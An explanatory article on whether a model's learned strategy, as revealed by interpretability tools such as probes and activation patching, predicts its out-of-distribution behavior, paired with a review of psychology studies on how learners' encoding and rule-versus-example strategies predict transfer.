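# Predicting how trained models behave on unfamiliar data from the strategy they learned

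## What does it mean to predict a model's behavior from its strategy?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following steps written by a programmer. Predicting its behavior from its strategy means finding out how it gets from an input to an answer, and using that to forecast what it will do on inputs unlike the ones it learned from. People more often base forecasts on accuracy, the share of answers that are right, which is easy to measure without looking inside the model. But two models can answer every test question correctly by different methods, and those methods may give different answers when the questions change.

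### Why a perfect score leaves the rule open

Developers start with a large collection of inputs and their correct answers, called labels. A training algorithm runs the model on part of the collection, the training data, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the outputs move toward the labels. The rest is test data, which is not used in training, so a model cannot score well on it by memorizing.

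When a dataset is split at random into training and test data, the test data are in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same source as the training data, in roughly the same proportions. Data that differ in source or proportions are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the change from ID to OOD data is called a distribution shift. Such shifts are common. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gathers 29 datasets that contain them, with causes including blurred or noisy images, a new drawing style, a different background, a camera in another place and the passage of time. In one collection of faces, the training images show mostly blond women and black-haired men, while the test images show mostly blond men. A model meant to recognize hair color could do well on the training images by recognizing sex, and would then fail on the test images.

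In an invented example, a model has to pick the larger of two positive whole numbers written without leading zeros. In every training and test pair, the two numbers differ in length, such as 7 and 52 or 310 and 48. The model could solve the task by picking the number with more digits or by picking the number with the greater value. The longer number is always greater, so both rules score 100% on the 1,000 test pairs, and testing on another million pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

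Given 0.65 and 0.8, the digit rule picks 0.65 and the value rule picks 0.8. On a test set containing only pairs like this, where the longer decimal is smaller, the digit rule scores 0% and the value rule scores 100%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training looks for a predictor *f* with a low expected error *R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)] on the training distribution *P*, where ℓ measures how far the prediction for input *X* lies from the label *Y*. Training is underspecified when many predictors reach about the same low error, much as many solutions can fit a system with more unknowns than equations. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats out-of-distribution (OOD) performance as undetermined by definition, because the training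 objective contains only in-distribution (ID) data.

Not every failure under a shift comes from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the image lacked. If so, the best possible ID predictor had to use it, and every well-trained copy should show the same flaw. With underspecification, copies that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets their initial weights, score alike on ID data but disagree with each other on OOD data. Looking at each copy's strategy might help in this case, because the ID scores don't distinguish the copies.

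### Which level of description "strategy" refers to

"How does it solve the task?" can be a question about several things. The standard way of separating them goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr. In an early memo, Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four nearly independent levels at which one needs to understand a nervous system. Marr's later version has three, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply those three to AI:

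- The **computational** level states what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution looks like.
- The **algorithmic** level states by what procedure, and with what representations, the system arrives at its answer.
- The **implementation** level states which physical parts carry the procedure out.

Ku and colleagues illustrate the difference with birds. All birds face the same aerodynamic problem of flight, and different species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring. Muscles and feathers would belong to the implementation. In the number task, the problem is to find the larger number, counting digits is one procedure, and the implementation is whichever weights do the counting.

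"Strategy" here means the algorithm a model has learned, which can be quite unlike what a person would do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that learned modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. A person might add and carry, but the model had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

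Two models can use different strategies and still make the same choices. One might compare two numbers digit by digit from the left, while another might subtract them and check the sign. If both procedures are free of errors, they give the same answer on every pair, including decimals, so knowing which one a model uses doesn't help predict its choices. When strategies can give different answers, a useful description has to be detailed enough to distinguish them on the inputs the model will face. For example, digit counting and the rule "ignore the decimal point and compare what remains as whole numbers" both wrongly pick 0.65 as larger than 0.8. But given 0.05 and 0.8, digit counting picks 0.05 because it has more digits, while the other rule picks 0.8 because 8 is greater than 5.

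### Three forecasts, and what each may draw on

If we know that a model counts digits, we can predict **which rule** it will follow on decimals. It will pick the longer one. Making this prediction requires access to the model and some ID data, but no decimals. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same restriction in an experiment with strings of parentheses, where two rules again agree on all the ID data but score 0% and 100% on the OOD test. Some of the predictors used other models, whose OOD behavior was already known, to learn which internal signs go with which rule, but all the predictors had only ID information about the new model.

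Predicting which of several models will be most accurate is a different task, and knowing each model's rule is not enough to do it. The digit counter scores 30% if the longer decimal is the greater one in 300 of 1,000 new pairs, but 90% if that holds in 900 of them, in which case it may well beat a model that compares values but makes mistakes. So it helps to know something about the new data. In the version of the task that Yu and colleagues standardized, a method receives the trained model, labeled ID data and the new inputs without their labels, and it returns either an estimate of the accuracy or a score that should rise with it. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) aims at a stricter version, in which the method ranks models without any data from the new domain, labeled or not.

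The narrowest forecast is about **which answers** the model will get right. The digit counter is right about 0.85 and 0.6 and wrong about 0.65 and 0.8, so each input needs a separate forecast. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, treat this as estimating the probability that a model's output on a given input is correct. Their methods may use the new input without its label, and a set of in-distribution examples for which it is known whether the model was right.

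Anyone with enough labeled out-of-distribution (OOD) data can measure a model's accuracy on it directly, so there is nothing to predict. Those labels are still useful for grading predictions afterwards. Methods that don't have that many labels differ in how much information about the OOD data they use, and a successful prediction is more impressive when the method used less. For example, prediction is easier for a method that has examined the new inputs than for one that has not.

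### The tools for looking inside

Most of these models are Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. The numbers at a given layer and position are **activations**. Within a layer, **attention heads** carry information between positions. In a language model, each head weights the current position and the earlier ones by how much it draws on each. Together, these weights form the head's attention pattern, which researchers can inspect.

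*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a guide and tool for non-experts, divides the techniques into observing and intervening. Observing means reading the activations without changing them, which can show what a model represents. Intervening means changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output, which can show what the model uses.

A **probe** is a classifier used to observe what a model's activations contain. To find out whether the number-comparing model encodes length, a researcher would record its activations on several hundred pairs and train a small classifier to read the digit counts from them. If the classifier works on fresh pairs, the activations contain that information. A model that compares values might still encode length without using it, which is why Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. In *Understanding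 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the peak of this work to 2016–2019. It produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but they urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone.

**Ablation** is the bluntest intervention. The researcher replaces a component's activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset, or makes a head attend equally to all available positions, and checks what the model can no longer do. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations encode several facts at once, including that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component does damage if the component matters for any of these, so the damage alone doesn't show which one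 it was.

**Activation patching** is more selective because it swaps in activations from another input. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark, because the prompts differ only in the landmark. Repeating this for each component shows which ones carry that information.

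Copying a component's activations from a run that shows the behavior into one that does not tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components can produce the behavior on its own, knocking out one changes nothing, which can wrongly suggest that it plays no role. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts tested, so they can't support a forecast of behavior on other kinds.

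Patching is also slow. With 1,000 components and 100 prompts, it takes about 100,000 runs of the model. **Attribution patching**, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, is a faster approximation. It calculates how steeply the output changes with each activation and assumes that this slope stays constant over the full swap. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), two forward runs and one backward run per prompt cover every component, so the same job takes 200 forward and 100 backward runs. The approximation is inaccurate where the slope changes during the swap. For example, if the output changes with the square of the swap, the slope at the start is zero, so the method estimates no effect even though the full swap has one. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a few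 components often account for most of the error, and that measuring some components exactly helps to correct the estimates for the rest.

Such searches find a **circuit**, a subset of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's performance on a given task. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers usually do not claim to have found the smallest such subset.

### How to tell whether a forecast is good

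The usual measures for yes-or-no forecasts are precision and recall. Suppose 10 of 20 models compare by value, and a detector flags 8 models as doing so, 6 of them correctly. **Precision** is the share of flagged models that do compare by value, 6 out of 8 or 0.75. **Recall** is the share of value-comparing models that the detector flagged, 6 out of 10 or 0.6. A detector that flags only the clearest cases can have high precision and still miss most of the models that compare by value.

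Many predictors return a score instead of a yes or no. **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers get 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a model is right 95% of the time, a predictor that always answers "right" is correct 95% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair is tied. In the number task, every model has 100% ID accuracy, so using ID accuracy to predict which rule a model learned also gives an AUROC of 0.5.

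When the goal is to choose among models, researchers compare the predicted order with the true one. Spearman's **rank correlation** is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's predicted and actual place. If a method ranks four models A, B, C, D and the true order is B, A, C, D, then A and B are each one place off, Σ*d*² is 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. The correlation depends only on order, so it can be 1 even when the best of the four models gets only 30% of the new inputs right.

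## Does the way students encode a problem predict transfer?

Two students can do equally well on the same exercises and then perform differently on an unfamiliar problem. Psychologists faced this difficulty with people long before it arose with neural networks. They call applying what one learned on one kind of problem to another kind **transfer**. Many have tried to predict it from **encoding**, meaning which features of a problem a learner registers and how the learner represents them.

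Few studies convincingly test both whether encoding predicts transfer and whether it causes it. To test prediction, a study has to measure encoding before the transfer test, because the test itself may teach the learner something. It also has to compare learners who performed about equally on the original material, because otherwise their scores on that material could predict transfer just as well. To test causation, it also has to change the encoding and see whether transfer changes too.

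### Two encodings behind one rule

Robert Siegler's 1976 experiments used a balance scale with evenly spaced pegs on each side of the fulcrum, the point on which the beam turns. An experimenter puts weights on one peg on each side, holds the beam still and asks a child which side will go down. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance for each side and compare the results. Three weights on the second peg give 6 and two weights on the fourth peg give 8, so the side with two weights goes down.

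McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe the four rules that Siegler used to classify children's answers. Children using Rule I consider only weight. Those using Rule II also consider distance, but only when the weights are equal. Those using Rule III always consider both and guess when they conflict, and those using Rule IV multiply weight by distance. About 90% of the children fitted one of the four rules. In a later version of the test with 24 problems, a child who follows Rule I perfectly gets 12 right, so any two such children have the same score.

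Siegler gave practice problems to 5-year-olds and 8-year-olds who were all using Rule I. The children predicted which side would drop and then saw what happened. Some practiced on distance problems, which have equal weights on different pegs, and afterwards both age groups were very likely to use Rule II. Others practiced on conflict problems, where one side has more weight and the other has more distance. In this group, the 8-year-olds usually moved up to Rule II or III, while the 5-year-olds stayed on Rule I or became inconsistent.

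So knowing a child's rule was not enough to predict what the child would learn from conflict problems. Siegler then checked what the younger children were encoding by asking them to reproduce an arrangement of weights. They usually got the number of weights right but rarely put them on the correct pegs. In a series of conflict problems, a child who doesn't register the pegs must see the scale sometimes drop on the heavier side and sometimes not, for no visible reason.

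Next he trained younger children to represent distance correctly. This training alone did not change their predictions, but they then learned from practice on conflict problems, as the older children had.

This is good evidence that encoding matters, because Siegler changed how children encoded the problem instead of only comparing children who already differed. A 5-year-old and an 8-year-old differ in many other ways, and the training rules out most of those differences as explanations. The training alone also had no effect on predictions. If it had simply taught the children the answer, they would have started using distance at once. It may still have hinted that they should pay attention to distance.

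The reconstruction test had limits as a predictor, though. Five-year-olds learned from distance problems even though children of that age misplaced the weights in the test. Perhaps when the weights are equal, their positions on the pegs are the only difference left to notice. Siegler was also predicting who would benefit from a particular lesson, which is not quite the same as predicting who will solve a new kind of problem without one.

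### What learners treat as similar

Textbook physics problems have many more features than a balance scale, which has only two that matter. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) studied how people encode these problems by asking experts and novices to sort them into groups. Novices tended to group problems that involved the same objects, such as inclined planes, while experts tended to group them by the physical principle used to solve them, such as conservation of energy.

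Chi and VanLehn (2012), in *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features*, explain the usual distinction between surface features and deep structure. Surface features are the objects and concepts that a problem explicitly describes. Deep structure has many definitions, but in problem-solving research it often means the procedure or principle behind the solution.

The sorting result is a weak basis for predicting transfer. Experts have had far more training than novices and solve more problems, so we could predict that they would do better on new ones without knowing how they sort. The useful comparison is between learners with similar marks, who may still differ in understanding. Chi and VanLehn cite a 2002 study by Kim and Pak of students who had each solved about 1,000 mechanics problems on average. It found no correlation between the students' problem-solving ability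 and their understanding of concepts such as force and acceleration.

Kaminske's *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* summarizes two experiments in which Menendez (2026) used a grouping task to forecast transfer directly. Participants watched a short video about metamorphosis in ladybugs. Before and after the video, they judged pairs of animal pictures, deciding whether one animal could grow up to look like the other or have a baby that looked like it. They also arranged animal pictures on a screen by similarity, and Menendez measured the distances between them.

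Participants grouped the animals differently than a biologist would, putting snakes with worms, for instance, and shrimp with other aquatic animals. In both experiments, the closer a learner had placed an animal to the ladybug, the more readily that learner extended metamorphosis to it. This closeness predicts where people will apply an idea, which is different from predicting whether they'll be right. Someone who thinks of a shrimp as a kind of fish has no particular reason to connect it with insects.

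In the first experiment, participants arranged the pictures at the start of the first session, so their arrangements could be used to predict transfer. In the second, they arranged them at the end, when the lesson could already have influenced their choices. The result held both times, which is reassuring. But learners who scored higher on the pre-test also transferred more, so prior knowledge could explain some of the link between grouping and transfer.

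### Describing what two stories have in common

In a well-known puzzle, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to destroy it would also damage the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions at once. Without help, at most about 10% of people think of it.

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested whether people would find this solution after reading about the same idea in another setting. In one story, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads that converge on it. In another, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having people surround it and throw their buckets of water at once. Gick and Holyoak wanted readers to form a **schema**, a general idea separate from the details of either story. They first tried to produce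 one from a single story, by having people summarize it or by stating the principle, but using two stories led to more transfer.

People who got two stories wrote down how the stories were alike, and the researchers rated the descriptions as good, intermediate or poor by how much of the convergence idea they contained. The participants then tried to solve the tumor problem, with no mention of the stories. Chi and VanLehn report that 91% of people who wrote a good description solved it without a hint, compared with 30% of those who wrote a poor one.

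The descriptions came first, as they must if they affect transfer, but nobody assigned people to write good or poor ones. Careful readers may write better descriptions and also be better at puzzles. The gap of 61 percentage points also compares only the two ends of the scale and leaves out the middle. Chi and VanLehn call the result unequivocal, which is too strong given the results when others repeated the experiment.

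Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, randomly divided 77 University of Michigan students into four groups. Without a hint, 47% of those who read two relevant stories and compared them found the solution, versus 16% of those who read the same stories without comparing them. Once the experimenters hinted that the stories might help, the totals rose to 68% and 74%, respectively. So students who had not compared the stories could use the idea just as well, but they needed a hint that it applied.

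The quality of the students' descriptions predicted transfer less reliably. Catrambone and Holyoak set a low bar, counting a description as adequate if it mentioned at least one element of the solution. Without a hint, 7 of the 12 students with adequate descriptions (58%) solved the problem, compared with 2 of the other 7 (29%). In a group this small, that gap could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = .20), and it vanished when solutions reached after a hint were also counted.

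In a second experiment, 97 students read two stories, spent about half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, and tried the tumor problem either right afterward or a week later. Without a hint, 6% to 11% of each group solved it, about the rate expected of people who had never seen the stories. Even the students with adequate descriptions did no better. But counting solutions found after a hint, 78% of them succeeded, compared with 48% of the students with poor descriptions.

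In this second experiment, the descriptions predicted who could use the idea after a hint, but not who would think of using it without one. The first experiment tended to show the opposite, with a gap before the hint and none after it. The groups were so small that neither pattern deserves much confidence by itself. The near-total failure without a hint is harder to dismiss, and it shows that writing a decent schema is not sufficient for transfer.

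Catrambone and Holyoak did eventually get unprompted transfer after a week. They gave students three stories instead of two, asked detailed questions that directed attention to the relevant parts, and reworded the tumor problem slightly to bring out a feature it shared with the stories. The rewording changes how students encode the new problem, not how they encoded the stories, so no measure taken during training can capture its effect.

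### Redrawing a worksheet from memory

*Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) provides the best evidence that the way students encode a problem can predict transfer when their accuracy does not. Its first experiment included 128 eighth graders from four classes at one school. Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to one of two ways of learning about density, balancing the groups by science marks.

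Both groups worked on the same sheet, which shows three companies that transport clowns by bus, with two buses per company. Each company's buses differ in size and number of clowns but are equally crowded, with one clown per compartment in the first company, three in the second and two in the third. These are "contrasting cases", meaning that the designers chose the differences to make a particular feature stand out. For example, two of the buses hold the same number of clowns but have different numbers of compartments, so that students notice that size matters.

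The **tell-and-practice** group first read a page that explained density, gave the formula (mass divided by volume) and worked through an example. They then calculated the density for each company. The **inventing** group's page explained what an index is, with examples such as a batting average, and asked them to invent a "crowdedness index", but did not give the formula. They had to use the same procedure to give each company a single number, with larger numbers for more crowded buses.

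The next day, before any further teaching, students had ten minutes to redraw the sheet from memory. They earned a point for each pair of buses that shared a ratio of clowns to compartments, provided that the other pairs had different ratios. The ratio didn't have to match the original sheet. For example, drawing two clowns in one compartment and six in three would earn a point, but two in one and six in four would not. The maximum was three points.

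The researchers also scored recall of six surface details they had planted in the sheet, such as wheels that did not line up with the compartments and the line styles of the buses. They did this to rule out the possibility that one group was simply more interested or had a better memory, in which case it should have remembered more of everything.

The inventing group reproduced 75.5% of the ratio structure and the tell-and-practice group 52.3%, while their scores for surface details were similar (27.1% and 31.3%). Of the tell-and-practice students, 19% wrote the density formula on their drawing, although it was not on the original. They reproduced the ratios about as often as classmates who left the formula out (57% against 51%), so remembering the formula did not indicate that a student had noticed the ratio structure.

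Both groups then had three more lessons on density and speed, with each group taught in its own style. The tell-and-practice students heard a lecture on the importance of ratios in physics on the second day, while the inventing students heard it only after finishing all their inventing tasks. On a later test of ordinary word problems about density and speed, the inventing group scored 70.1% and the tell-and-practice group 75.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

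The main transfer test came three weeks after the lessons, as part of a biology test. It showed people standing on four trampolines, and students had to say how stiff each mat was. The answer is again a ratio, the number of people divided by the distance the mat sinks, but the lessons had not covered springs or stiffness. The inventing group used ratios for 53.5% of the trampolines and the tell-and-practice group for 23.0%. Students who did not use ratios tended to rely on one feature, such as the number of people, much as Siegler's younger children relied on weight alone.

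Besides comparing group averages, Schwartz and colleagues checked whether individual students who had redrawn more of the ratio structure used more ratios on the trampolines. They did, but the correlation was only 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation between students. In a second experiment with 120 students at the same school, it was 0.34, or about 12%. In both experiments, the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Knowing which lessons a student had received improved the prediction, so a single redrawing did not capture everything the lessons had changed. One possible reason is that students in the inventing group who missed the ratio in the clown lesson found it in a later one.

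The researchers randomized only how students were taught. The lessons changed both what students encoded and how often they transferred, but they could have affected transfer in some way other than through encoding. For instance, students in the inventing group might have learned a habit of comparing several cases, which a problem with four trampolines would trigger. The second experiment tested this by giving half the students only one trampoline. The inventing group kept its advantage, which suggests that it had learned something about ratios.

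Ability is harder to rule out. Students with higher science grades redrew more of the structure and also transferred more, and the calculation linking redrawing to transfer did not adjust for grades. Some of that link may just reflect stronger students doing better at both. The second experiment's results, split by prior grades, give some idea of how the measures behave:

| Group in the second experiment | Ratio structure redrawn | Word problems correct | Ratios used on trampolines |
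|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing, higher grades | 73.1% | 75.0% | 64.0% |
| Inventing, lower grades | 46.9% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Tell-and-practice, higher grades | 48.1% | 72.9% | 32.9% |
| Tell-and-practice, lower grades | 23.2% | 56.5% | 8.7% |

Word-problem scores depend on grades and hardly at all on the type of lesson, while redrawing and transfer depend on both. In the middle two rows, students with lower grades who invented scored 16 points below the stronger tell-and-practice students on word problems, yet transferred more often. Their redrawings were slightly worse too, so ranking the four groups by redrawing gives the same wrong order for transfer as ranking them by word problems. But the two groups' redrawing scores are almost equal, which is much closer to how they transferred.

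Accuracy during the lessons would have been an even worse predictor of transfer. In the second experiment, the tell-and-practice students got 91.8% of the worksheet answers right and the inventing students 84.7%, but the inventing students did better on transfer.

Schwartz and colleagues also filmed some pairs of students working on the clown sheet. Inventing pairs shifted their attention from one company to another 20.1 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for tell-and-practice pairs, who mostly applied the formula to one company after another. Among the inventing pairs, however, those that switched more did not do better at redrawing, and the pair that switched most, 42 times, never found the common ratio. Film can show that students are searching for a structure, but finding out whether they succeeded takes a separate test.

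### Doubts about transfer and about the measures

The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued in 1993 that transfer is rare, and that many apparent successes come from experiments that practically tell people to use what they have just learned. The tumor studies are open to this criticism, because a student who reads two odd stories and then immediately gets an odd puzzle may well guess that they are related. In a 1986 study by Spencer and Weisberg, which Catrambone and Holyoak discuss, unprompted transfer was extremely rare once the context changed, and the quality of people's schemas made no difference.

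The rarity of transfer is also a problem for forecasting, because researchers can't distinguish a good measure of encoding from a useless one when very few people succeed. Catrambone and Holyoak make a similar point about Spencer and Weisberg's result. Most participants wrote poor descriptions and almost nobody transferred, so the study could hardly have detected an effect of schema quality.

The trampoline test is less vulnerable to Detterman's objection. Students encountered it in a biology test weeks after the lessons, and many still transferred. Schwartz and colleagues also suspect that the usual way of teaching helps make transfer look rare. They surveyed 70 articles on transfer in math and science learning from 2003 to 2008 and found that 75% of the studies used tell-and-practice teaching in both the treatment and the control condition. Most of the studies therefore could not test whether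 other teaching would have produced more transfer.

Chi and VanLehn attribute most failures of transfer to shallow learning of the original problem. That explanation risks being circular if the only evidence of shallow learning is the failure to transfer. It becomes testable when researchers measure learning separately, before testing transfer, as they did with the redrawn worksheets. The students who wrote adequate descriptions but still missed the tumor solution a week later are evidence that transfer depends on more than depth of learning.

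Students' reports of their own learning strategies may be a poor predictor of transfer. The Study Process Questionnaire, which is widely used in education research, asks students how they approach studying, including how much they engage in "deep learning". *Teaching for Transfer* (LoGiudice, 2020) reports four correlational studies of whether scores on the questionnaire predict transfer, using outcomes from real university courses, and finds little evidence that they do. One of the studies used a version tied to a specific context, so the problem is probably not just that the questions were too general. LoGiudice points to the difficulty of capturing learning strategies through self-reports. A student can sincerely report looking for the underlying idea and still have missed it, as the pair who switched between companies 42 times did.

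## Do people who learn rules extrapolate differently from people who learn examples?

In a **function-learning** task, a person sees an input, guesses the output and then sees the correct value. All the practice inputs come from a middle range. After practice, the experimenter stops giving feedback and asks about new inputs, some within that range (interpolation) and some outside it (extrapolation).

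Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, used a version about an organism on Mars that absorbs one made-up element and releases another. The function is V-shaped. If the organism absorbs an amount *x*, it releases 229.2 − 2.197*x* when *x* is below 100 and 2.197*x* − 210 when *x* is above 100. People practice on odd numbers between 80 and 120. Suppose three people have learned these well and now get two new inputs:

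| What the person learned | Answer for 110 | Answer for 140 |
|---|---|---|
| The V-shaped rule | about 32 | about 98 |
| The practiced examples | about 32 | about 51 |
| A zigzag that turns every 20 units | about 32 | about 10 |

The person who memorized examples has none for inputs above 119, so they repeat the answer for 119. The zigzag fits the practice data as well as the V does. Of the 71 people whose results Herzog and Goldwater could use, 12 extrapolated with the zigzag.

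### What people do outside the practiced range

*Extrapolation* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997) reported the first systematic study of this kind. In it, 108 Purdue University students predicted how much arousal a given amount of an unknown substance would cause. Different groups learned a straight line, an exponential curve or a quadratic curve shaped like an upside-down U. Everyone practiced on 200 trials with inputs from 30 to 70, then completed 45 trials without feedback, split equally between inputs below, inside and above that range.

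By the end of practice, the average error was only 2.4 units on a scale of 250, and it was 3.2 for new inputs inside the practiced range. Outside that range, most people gave outputs far beyond those they had practiced and roughly followed the curve. In the quadratic group, 29 of 36 people did this at both ends, 5 did it only at the low end, and 2 gave flat answers at both ends. DeLosh and colleagues point out that these differences could not have been seen from practice and interpolation scores alone.

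Even the people who extrapolated gave answers that were, on average, too low for the straight line and too high for both curves. DeLosh and colleagues compared these errors with the predictions of several models. A model that learns a polynomial formula gets the line and the quadratic right everywhere, so it doesn't make the same errors as people. A model that only associates inputs with practiced outputs can't extrapolate far enough. The best match was a hybrid called EXAM, which stores examples and extends a straight line through the closest ones to answer outside the practiced range.

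The quadratic function was *y* = 210 − (*x* − 50)²/12, which gives 77 for an input of 10. Someone who repeats the answer for 30, the nearest practiced input, says 177. Someone who remembers the outputs for 30 and 32 and extends a line through them says 113, which is still too high but much closer.

It is hard to infer a person's strategy from how they extrapolate on the V, because each arm is straight and extending a line through two remembered points on the same arm gives exactly the right answer. A person who does well on the V may have learned the rule during practice, or may have remembered examples and worked out the rest when asked.

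### Testing the label on other tasks

In 2014, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, used extrapolation on the V-shaped function to label people as rule learners or example learners. McDaniel, Wally and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Student Learning*, describe the procedure, which has two steps:

1. Anyone whose average error in the last practice block is 10 or more counts as a non-learner and gets neither label.
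2. For everyone else, the researchers calculate the average extrapolation error and a 95% confidence interval around it. Someone who always repeated the answer from the edge of the practiced range would have an average error of 34.72. People whose whole interval lies below 34.72 are rule learners, and the rest are example learners.

For instance, a person with an average error of 20 and an interval from 14 to 26 counts as a rule learner. A person with an average error of 30 and an interval from 24 to 36 counts as an example learner, even though their answers were somewhat more accurate than flat answers would be. So "example learner" is the default label, and it can include people who tried to use a rule but applied it erratically. It would also include the zigzag learners if Herzog and Goldwater hadn't checked for them separately.

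Participants were labeled as rule learners based on how they extrapolated on this task, so citing their better extrapolation on it as evidence that strategy predicts extrapolation would be circular. The label has to predict something the researchers didn't use to assign it. In the 2014 study, participants also did two unrelated categorization tasks over the following weeks, and their labels predicted how they classified new items. *Learning Introductory Biology*, a later study using the same labels, reports that working memory and fluid intelligence together explained only 10.4% of the variation in the 2014 study's labels, so the label isn't just a measure of ability.

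Little and McDaniel (2014), in *Individual differences in category learning*, also asked people how they had learned. In one task, made-up words ending in "k" are animals and those ending in "t" are plants. After learning that "lonsink" is an animal, a person has to classify "lonsint", which is a plant under the rule but looks like "lonsink". According to Herzog and Goldwater, people's reports of finding a rule or memorizing matched how they classified such words.

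In their own study, Herzog and Goldwater tested more broadly whether strategies carry over, giving 96 people recruited online five strategy tasks and three working-memory tasks. Being labeled a rule learner on the V task correlated with finding the rule in a shape-sorting task (0.40), finding it in the word task (0.32), and matching objects in pictures by their role instead of their appearance (0.31). The correlation with a task about food allergies (0.24) was not statistically significant. After dropping the allergy task, which fit poorly with the others, they found a common strategy factor that was almost unrelated to working memory (a correlation of 0.03).

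These results suggest that people have fairly stable tendencies, but labeling someone a rule learner or an example learner is a weak basis for predicting what that person will do. If two tasks each split people evenly into rule and example learners, and the underlying tendencies had a correlation of 0.40, the labels would agree for about 63% of people, compared with 50% by chance.

### Chemistry and biology exams

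Frey, Cahill and McDaniel (2017), in *Students' Concept Building Approaches*, tested whether classifying students as rule learners or example learners could predict their grades in general and organic chemistry. *Using Students' Concept-building Tendencies to Better Characterize Average-Performing Student Learning* (Frey, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that rule learners averaged 13 percentage points higher than example learners on organic chemistry exams, even after accounting for their general chemistry performance and their scores on the ACT, a college admissions test.

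Among students who did the task in both general and organic chemistry, up to a year and a half apart, 85% got the same label both times. They saw the same function each time, though, so some may have remembered it.

If the labels "rule learner" and "example learner" reflect strategy, rule learners should do better mainly on unfamiliar questions. In a 2018 study of introductory chemistry, summarized by the American Society for Cell Biology, the 351 rule learners did better than the 363 example learners on final exam questions that required transfer, but not on questions like those they had practiced. A difference in general ability would probably have affected both kinds of question.

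Frey, McDaniel and colleagues then studied 82 students at a different college with a different teaching method. They found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant, which they attribute to the small sample. The exams may also have contributed, since only 5% of the questions were very different from what students had practiced.

*Learning Introductory Biology* found the advantage on transfer questions again, this time using questions that the researchers had designed in advance either to require transfer or not. It compared 46 rule learners with 21 example learners. Another 88 students never became accurate enough on the Mars task to be labeled, so the method gave no forecast for more than half of the students who took the task.

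McDaniel, Cahill and Frey worked on all four of these studies, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat them. The studies also can't show that learning rules causes better transfer, because nobody randomly assigned students to be rule learners.

### Knowing a rule without using it

Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, argue that some people labeled as example learners have learned the rule. In their first experiment, 511 people learned eight points on each of three falling exponential curves and predicted the next five. They also chose which of six graphs best matched the curve. Two of the graphs were straight lines, two were exponential curves and two were bell-shaped curves.

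On the first curve, 67% of the people who extrapolated like example learners chose the right shape, and 37% also chose the right slope. Guessing would give 33% and 17%. Some of them may have checked the graphs against points they remembered, but Said and Fischer consider this unlikely because people did no better at extrapolating after seeing the graphs.

In a second experiment with 660 people, some drew their predictions on a grid instead of typing numbers. Said and Fischer counted 50% to 57% of those who drew as rule learners, compared with 17% to 19% of those who typed, but they scored the drawings by a different standard. When they required the drawn curves to get steeper at every step, only 20% to 29% qualified. The second experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the first.

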